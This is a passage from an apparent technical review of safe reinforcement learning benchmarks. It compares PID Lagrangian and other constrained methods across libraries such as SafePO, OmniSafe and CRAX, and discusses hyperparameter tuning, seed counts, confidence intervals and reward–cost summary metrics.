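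The separate test also showed that SB-TRPO's speed comes from dropping the value network and has little to do with the new update rule. One SB-TRPO update took 0.26 seconds without a value network and 8.12 seconds with one, compared with 6.59 seconds for CPO.

The choice of library affected which baselines SB-TRPO was compared with. Wagner and colleagues left out CRPO, saying its code was not public, but OmniSafe has contained a version since at least 2023.

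Wagner and colleagues' code release comes closest to the ideal procedure. They supply a copy of SafePO with their method in its own file, next to PPO-Lag and the other algorithms, and separate files for the versions with value networks. One command trains several algorithms with a chosen limit, β, number of seeds and number of steps. The printed example lists only four of the ten baselines and two of the seven tasks, so a user has to add the rest. A run at SafePO's usual limit of 25 would have let readers check that the copy reproduces the library's published results, but they report none.

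### Does PID control beat a plain multiplier?

In 2020, Stooke and colleagues proposed PID control to damp the swings in cost under the plain multiplier rule. They reported a new state of the art in Safety Gym, which one of them, Joshua Achiam, had helped to create. Their claim has since been tested in several codebases.

| Study | Code | During training | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stooke and colleagues | their own version of PPO | smaller swings, fewer violations | best results in Safety Gym at the time, by their account |
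| Sootla and colleagues | safety-starter-agents | somewhat more stable | similar to TRPO-Lag |
| Ji and colleagues | SafePO | smaller swings | on PointGoal1, lower cost and lower reward than PPO-Lag |
| Spoor and colleagues | OmniSafe | not compared here | plain rule best in 7 of 16 cases, PID in 6 |
| Wagner and colleagues | SafePO, limit of 0 | not compared here | more cost-free episodes on all 7 tasks, lower safe reward on 6 |
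| Tomilin and colleagues | CRAX | fewer violations | higher reward in 11 of 24 cases, lower in 12 |

The claim about training is well supported. Teams using four different programs all found that PID control made training steadier or reduced violations. On CRAX's easiest level, it reduced violations in every task where either method exceeded the limit.

There is no such agreement about the final policy. In CRAX, PID control and PPO-Lag earned the same reward in one of 24 cases, and each earned more in about half of the others. PID control finished within the limit in 19 cases and PPO-Lag in 23, but neither ever exceeded it by more than 1.5. Someone who only needs a good final policy has little reason to prefer PID control, though someone training a real robot might still prefer it.

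Sootla and colleagues attribute the similar final results to their different goal of staying within the budget in practically every episode. That could explain why PID control did not catch up with Sauté RL, but not why it was no better than TRPO-Lag, since PID control and TRPO-Lag both aim to stay within the budget on average.

These studies also tested quite different controllers. SafePO sets the proportional gain to 0.1. CRAX sets it to 10 but measures the violation per step, so in a 1,000-step episode its gain is equivalent to 0.01 in SafePO's units. Spoor and colleagues used 0.0001.

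The settings may also explain the results at a limit of 0. With SafePO's integral gain of 0.01 and an average cost of 17, the basic PID formula adds 0.17 to λ at every update, about five times as much as Adam adds in PPO-Lag. PID control may have produced safer policies on Wagner and colleagues' tasks only because its penalty grew faster.

### CRAX's ranking and its sweeps

Tomilin and colleagues ranked CRAX's methods on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The winner for each task and level is the method that earns the highest reward among those with a cost below 25.

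| Method | Wins out of 24 | Cases within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lag | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | 2 | 12% |
| PID Lagrangian | 1 | 79% |
| PPO minus cost | 1 | 50% |
| Sauté RL with PPO | 1 | 25% |

They call P3O and FOCOPS the strongest methods, and describe PPO-Lag as the safest but unable to reach high rewards. Counting wins is a rough measure, though. P3O won the hardest version of Lift with a reward of only 0.1, because most other methods got no reward. On the hardest version of Reach, CRPO had the highest reward of any method near the cost limit, but its cost, which rounds to 25.0, did not count as below the limit of 25.

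The settings are a bigger concern. CRAX takes its basic PPO settings from Brax, a library of simulated robots, and Tomilin and colleagues note that Brax's defaults were meant for locomotion without constraints. They therefore ran sweeps, training a method repeatedly while varying one setting at a time. The table shows the effect of lowering PPO's clipping threshold from 0.3 to 0.1. Each cell gives reward, then cost, after 300 million steps with three seeds.

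| Method | Clipping | Point Goal | Point Push | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | none | 36.8 / 24.8 | 50.3 / 24.2 | 112.9 / 24.3 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.3 | 33.9 / 23.8 | 25.3 / 24.6 | 38.0 / 25.6 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.1 | 37.2 / 24.9 | 81.2 / 24.9 | 108.7 / 24.3 |
| PID Lagrangian | 0.3 | 34.0 / 23.9 | 31.4 / 25.2 | 48.8 / 25.4 |
| PID Lagrangian | 0.1 | 37.3 / 25.0 | 81.4 / 25.1 | 94.6 / 24.1 |
| P3O | 0.3 | 34.3 / 24.7 | 34.0 / 25.3 | 28.9 / 32.2 |
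| P3O | 0.1 | 37.4 / 25.3 | 82.1 / 25.9 | 116.4 / 22.1 |

With PPO-Lag's clipping setting at its default of 0.3, FOCOPS earns twice as much reward as PPO-Lag on Point Push and three times as much on Reach. With the setting at 0.1, PPO-Lag is well ahead on Point Push and almost level on Reach. The change has nothing to do with safety, and FOCOPS does not use clipping. The main ranking uses 0.3, so some of FOCOPS's apparent advantage on these tasks comes from a poor choice of setting for its rivals.

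Tuning also improved FOCOPS. In a second set of sweeps, with 500 million steps, weakening its penalty on policy changes raised its reward on Point Push from 52.8 to 71.2, which is still below what the PPO-based methods reached in fewer steps.

PPO's own settings generally affected reward more than the safety settings did. For PPO-Lag on Point Push, multiplying the learning rate of λ by ten lowered the reward from 32.1 to 23.7, while the lower clipping threshold more than tripled the reward. A researcher who tunes a new safety rule but not the baseline's PPO settings may therefore miss the baseline's largest possible improvement. Cost was much less sensitive than reward. For PPO-Lag, PID control and FOCOPS, it stayed within about 1.5 of the limit on Point Goal and Point Push in all but one configuration.

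Sauté RL's low position probably also reflects its settings. Sootla and colleagues set the budget's discount factor to 1 in all their experiments. Tomilin and colleagues used 0.99, and also tried 0.95 and 0.999. On Point Goal, the policy had a cost of 93.6 at 0.99, almost as high as plain PPO's. At 0.999, its cost fell to 0.2, but its reward was −0.6. A factor of 1 might well have produced the same extreme caution, but Tomilin and colleagues did not test it.

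### What equal tuning requires

Sweeps like these used to require too much computation for most safe reinforcement learning research. Sweeping the shared settings takes at least 378 runs, or about 113 billion steps. This would take about two days on one GPU at the speed Tomilin and colleagues measured for PPO on Reach. In Safety-Gymnasium, the simulation alone would take more than two months at its top speed of 20,000 steps per second.

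The sweeps are only a partial remedy because they cover just three tasks at the easiest level, and the sweep of shared settings leaves out CRPO, Sauté RL and PPO with the cost subtracted. Varying one setting at a time can also miss good combinations, which Andrychowicz and colleagues found to be common in ordinary PPO.

In a fair comparison, the researcher would give each method the same number of trials, choose its best settings on a few tasks, and then compare the methods on other tasks with new seeds. The new seeds matter because the best score from several trials is partly due to luck. If a researcher tries five equally good settings and reports the best score, that score will be 1.16 standard errors too high on average, assuming normally distributed errors. The score of a baseline that gets only one trial does not have this upward bias.

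Even when every method gets the same number of trials, the researchers may know some methods better than others. Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang, for example, helped invent CUP and develop SafePO. In SafePO's published results for PointGoal1, CUP had the lowest cost of all the constrained methods. Outside runs were less successful. In GoodEureka's run on the same task, CUP behaved much like plain PPO, and in Wagner and colleagues' runs on PointGoal2, it had the highest cost of any method. The outside runs used different limits, tasks or versions, so they don't show that SafePO's developers favoured their own method. The developers may simply have known which settings CUP needed.

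Inventors don't always come out ahead on their own benchmark. Achiam helped create Safety Gym, but his CPO algorithm did not win there. Tuning can also be unequal when researchers have no motive to favor a method. Tomilin and colleagues did not invent FOCOPS and had no new algorithm to promote, but a default clipping threshold still gave FOCOPS an advantage over the PPO-based methods.

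## How many runs a comparison of reward and cost needs

Even when a researcher tunes every method equally, a comparison can give the wrong result by chance. Two runs of the same PPO-Lag program with the same settings can produce quite different policies. A gap between two implementations is evidence about their code only if it is large compared with the gaps between runs of a single implementation.

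### Why identical code gives different results

The seed determines the policy's initial weights, the actions it samples, the positions of the hazards and the order of the minibatches. Small early differences can grow because the agent learns from data that its own actions produce. In safe reinforcement learning, chance also affects the penalty. A robot that happens to hit many hazards early on pushes up the Lagrange multiplier λ, and then learns under a heavier penalty than an identical robot that hit fewer.

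Reusing a seed does not always reproduce a run. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained an Atari agent called DER 100 times on each of 26 games, then repeated the runs with the same 100 seeds. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, which they attribute to GPU operations whose results vary between runs. They also point out that a fixed seed may suit one algorithm better than another.

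Henderson and colleagues compared two groups of five TRPO runs that differed only in their seeds, and the groups' results were different enough to be mistaken for those of two algorithms. Hundal and colleagues had better grounds for attributing the gaps they found in nine Atari games to code, because they tested each gap against the spread between runs.

### Three kinds of spread

Suppose a researcher trains PPO-Lag with five seeds and tests each resulting policy for ten episodes. The 50 measured costs vary both between policies and between episodes of the same policy, and the researcher can use them to calculate a confidence interval.

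The standard deviation between runs is the spread of the five policies' average costs. It measures how much the outcome of training depends on luck.

The spread between test episodes is how much one policy's results vary, for example because some hazard layouts are harder than others. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) gives the example of a robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest. Its average score can equal that of a robot that makes a decent breakfast every day. The paper proposes subtracting a multiple of the spread from the average reward, where the user chooses the multiple. For cost, a cautious user would instead add that multiple of the spread to the average.

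The confidence interval describes how precisely the runs determine the mean:

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here x̄ is the mean of n runs, s is their standard deviation, and t depends on n. For a 95% interval, t is 2.78 with five runs and approaches 1.96 as n grows. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) gives the formula with 1.96 for any number of runs. With five normally distributed runs, a 95% interval calculated with 1.96 contains the true mean only about 88% of the time.

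Individual runs can differ widely even when the confidence interval is narrow. For anyone who cares how each agent behaves, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore recommends tolerance intervals, which should contain a stated share of all runs. It also warns that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims, and that even 30 may be too few if the results are heavily skewed.

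Extra test episodes cannot make up for too few training runs. If the standard deviation is 10 between runs and 35 between episodes, five runs with ten test episodes each give a standard error of 6.7. Testing each of the five policies for 1,000 episodes lowers this to 4.5, and further testing barely reduces it. Twenty runs with ten episodes each give a standard error of 3.3.

Some papers pool the spread between training runs with the spread between test episodes. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one standard deviation over five training seeds with 300 test episodes each. Treating these as 1,500 independent results gives a confidence interval about 1/25 as wide as treating the same standard deviation as the spread over five runs.

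### PointGoal1 with confidence intervals

OmniSafe's table for PointGoal1, with a cost limit of 25, lists average costs of 22.98 ± 8.45 for TRPO-Lag and 25.80 ± 34.99 for PPO-Lag. By the averages alone, only TRPO-Lag appears safe. The benchmark script uses five seeds, so the table below treats each ± value as the standard deviation across five runs.

| Algorithm | Average cost | Half-width of 95% interval | Interval |
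|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | 22.98 | 10.5 | 12.5 to 33.5 |
| PPO-Lag | 25.80 | 43.4 | −17.6 to 69.2 |
| CPO | 28.84 | 9.6 | 19.2 to 38.5 |
| PPO | 55.72 | 44.1 | 11.6 to 99.9 |

Every interval contains the cost limit of 25, so none of these algorithms can be called safe or unsafe. The same is true of all 16 constrained algorithms that OmniSafe lists for this task. Even plain PPO, which ignores cost, is not clearly over the limit. PPO-Lag's interval extends below zero, but a cost cannot be negative, so the normal approximation is poor here.

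The calculation is only illustrative, because the page mixes seeds and test episodes. One caption refers to ten assessment iterations "encompassing multiple random seeds". P3O's cost of 31.1 ± 80.03 cannot be a spread over five run averages. Costs are never negative, so the standard deviation of five averages can be at most √5 times their mean, or 69.5 here, which occurs when four of them are zero. Wagner and colleagues' results fail the same check. They describe their standard deviations as variability across five seeds, yet they report CPO's cost on CarCircle2 as 0.98 ± 6.63.

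The ± may not mean the same thing throughout OmniSafe's table. On PointGoal1 it is 35.55 for plain PPO and 11.27 for plain TRPO, a ratio close to √10, which we would expect if the first figure came from single episodes and the second from averages of ten. TRPO may instead be steadier, but the table is poor evidence that PPO-Lag varies four times as much as TRPO-Lag.

If the figures instead described 50 independent episodes, the half-widths would be 2.4 for TRPO-Lag and 9.9 for PPO-Lag. Both intervals would still contain 25, TRPO-Lag's only barely. But these intervals are too narrow, because ten episodes with one policy provide little information about what another seed would produce.

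The same uncertainty affects comparisons between libraries. PPO-Lag's cost on PointGoal1 is 37.6 in SafePO, about 12 higher than in OmniSafe. With five runs in each library and a standard deviation of 35 between runs, the standard error of the difference would be 22. Even with a standard deviation of 11, the standard error would be 7 and the gap would be less than two standard errors, so it is weak evidence that the programs differ.

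Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of runs before an experiment. The answer depends on the difference δ that the researcher wants to detect, the standard deviation σ between runs, and the acceptable risk of error. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a standard approximation is

$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \text{ runs per algorithm}$$

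If σ is 10, detecting a difference in cost of 10 takes about 16 runs per algorithm, and detecting a difference of 5 takes about 63. Detecting the gap of 2.8 between TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag would take about 200 per algorithm.

### Getting more from a few runs

Few researchers can run every task 200 times. Agarwal and colleagues propose methods that combine runs from many tasks, so that three to ten runs per task are more informative. They developed these methods after training five Atari agents 100 times on each of 26 games and checking what fewer runs would have shown. The median score over the games varied so much that reliable estimates needed 50 to 100 runs. Their results suggested that DER may be better than another agent, OTR, although OTR's published scores were higher.

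A stratified bootstrap interval estimates the uncertainty in an average over tasks. With five runs on each of ten tasks, the bootstrap draws five runs from each task's own five, allowing repeats, and averages all fifty scores. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the averages. Drawing within each task keeps every task's weight in the average the same.

The method works less well on a single task. Three runs can be resampled in only ten distinct combinations, and no combination's average can fall outside the range of the original runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that single-task intervals need at least 20 to 30 runs to be close to 95% reliable, compared with 5 to 10 per task for averages over the whole suite.

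A performance profile shows the share of runs that score above each possible threshold τ:

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

M is the number of tasks, N is the number of runs per task, and x is a normalised score. A single extreme run can move the curve by at most 1/(MN) at any point, but it can move an average by any amount.

The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of one algorithm beats a run of another, by any margin, on a randomly chosen task. On Procgen, a suite of 16 video games, one method had only a 40–50% chance of beating a predecessor it was supposed to improve on.

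Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. This makes sense for reward, but for cost it can hide the dangerous runs that a safety test is meant to find. If seven runs have a cost of 10 and the eighth has a cost of 200, the ordinary mean is 33.75, but the interquartile mean is 10 because it leaves out the eighth run.

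### Reward and cost together

These methods take one score per run, but a safe reinforcement learning run has both a reward and a cost. A bootstrap should draw the two as a pair, because runs with low cost often have low reward. Costs from different tasks also need a common scale, such as Ji and colleagues' normalised cost. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version that adds a small constant to both the cost and the limit for numerical stability. A profile of these costs shows the share of runs within the limit. To estimate the probability of improvement, a researcher could decide which of two runs is better using Ray and colleagues' rule, which puts compliance before reward.

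The choice of summary can change which method looks best. The table uses Wagner and colleagues' results for PointGoal2, where any cost makes an episode unsafe. Dividing the safe reward by the share of cost-free episodes gives the approximate reward in those episodes.

| Method | Reward, all episodes | Average cost | Cost-free episodes | Reward, cost-free episodes only | Reward, unsafe episodes as 0 |
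|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% | 6.3 | 0.95 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% | −1.5 | −1.3 |

Reporting average reward and average cost side by side preserves the most information but often gives no ranking. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) points out that it is generally unclear how much extra cost a gain in reward justifies.

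CPO ranks first by share of safe episodes, although its robot earns less reward than one that stands still. FOCOPS and CUP rank far above SB-TRPO by reward in safe episodes alone, although most of their episodes incur a cost. A method with one lucky safe episode out of a hundred could rank first on this second measure. The same problem arises when whole runs are judged against a cost limit of 25, so the reward among safe runs is useful only alongside the share of runs that were safe.

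Counting the reward from unsafe episodes as zero combines reward and safety in one score. FOCOPS still ranks first in the table, so Wagner and colleagues compare only methods with at least 50% cost-free episodes. The score is also misleading when rewards are negative. CPO's score rises from −1.5 to −1.3 because an unsafe episode, counted as zero, scores higher than a safe one.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* avoids negative scores by counting the training attempts that reach the goal without breaking any constraint. This count suits tasks with a clear goal but is less useful for a robot that has to run as fast as it safely can.

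*SafeOR-Gym* (2025), which tests OmniSafe's algorithms on problems such as running a power grid, first discards any algorithm that another beats on both reward and violations. It then scores the rest with 101 weightings of the two. These scores show how the ranking depends on the user's priorities, which a single figure such as SafePO's reward-to-cost ratio cannot show. However, rescaling violations to between 0 and 1 can make large differences look small, which sometimes favours high-reward methods.

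The estimated share of safe runs is also imprecise when there are few runs. If all five runs of an algorithm stay within the limit, the true share could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. With ten safe runs out of ten, it could be as low as 74%. Showing that at least 95% of runs are safe takes 59 runs, all within the limit.

### What an average under the limit can hide

The usual limit applies to the average cost, so individual episodes can exceed it, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. On CarCircle2, Wagner and colleagues' TRPO-Lag had an average cost of 18, which would meet the usual limit of 25. But 81% of its episodes had no cost, so the others averaged about 95. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) measures the size of the violation in episodes that exceed the limit, which would reveal this.

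An average over runs can be just as misleading. Four runs with a cost of 5 and one with a cost of 100 average 24, which is within the limit. With TRPO-Lag on Humanoid Velocity, one run may instead have pushed the average over the limit while the others stayed within it. OmniSafe lists a cost of 59.56 ± 117.37. If these figures describe five runs, they fit four runs with a cost of about 7 and one with a cost of about 270. The reward of 6,551 ± 58 gave little sign of any failure.

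A single average and a pooled ± do not show whether the bad results come from a few policies or from occasional episodes of every policy. If they come from a few policies, an engineer can test the trained policies and discard the bad ones. If they come from every policy, there may be no reliably safe policy to choose, and the engineer needs a different method or an additional safeguard.

### Twenty seeds in CRAX

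Tomilin and colleagues measured how much more seeds help in safe reinforcement learning. They trained CRAX's eight baselines with 20 seeds on all eight tasks at the easiest level, for 500 million steps per run. They calculated the half-width of the 95% interval as a percentage of the mean and averaged it over tasks, methods, and both reward and cost.

The half-width fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, then more slowly. Part of the early drop comes from the t multiplier in the formula, which falls from 12.7 with two runs to 2.8 with five and 2.3 with ten. If the spread between runs stayed the same, going from five seeds to ten would still reduce the half-width from 22% to about 13%. Tomilin and colleagues chose ten seeds for their main results. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on Point Push, Spider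 Lift and Walker Pathway, partly because some runs on the hardest tasks never learned a useful policy.

On Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A researcher who stopped after three runs could not have told from the interval that it was too narrow.

*Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, recommends far more runs, with at least 100 seeds for every algorithm and environment. It found that bootstrap intervals fail too often with few seeds. The recommendations differ partly because they answer different questions.

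| Purpose | Runs per algorithm and task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average over a suite of tasks | 5 to 10 | Agarwal and colleagues |
| CRAX's main results | 10 | Tomilin and colleagues |
| Average on one task | at least 20 to 30 | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Reliable bootstrap intervals when comparing algorithms | at least 100 | *Position* |
| Showing that at least 95% of runs are safe | 59, all of them safe | probability calculation |

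Ten seeds are a reasonable compromise for comparing rewards in CRAX, but they may be too few to tell whether a method is safe. Tomilin and colleagues' percentages combine reward and cost, so they do not show how precisely ten seeds estimate the cost alone. If the half-width for cost on Point Goal were also 5%, a method with an average cost of 25 would have an interval from about 23.8 to 26.3. Ten seeds would then be too few to tell whether FOCOPS, which has a cost of 25.1 on that task, is really over the limit.
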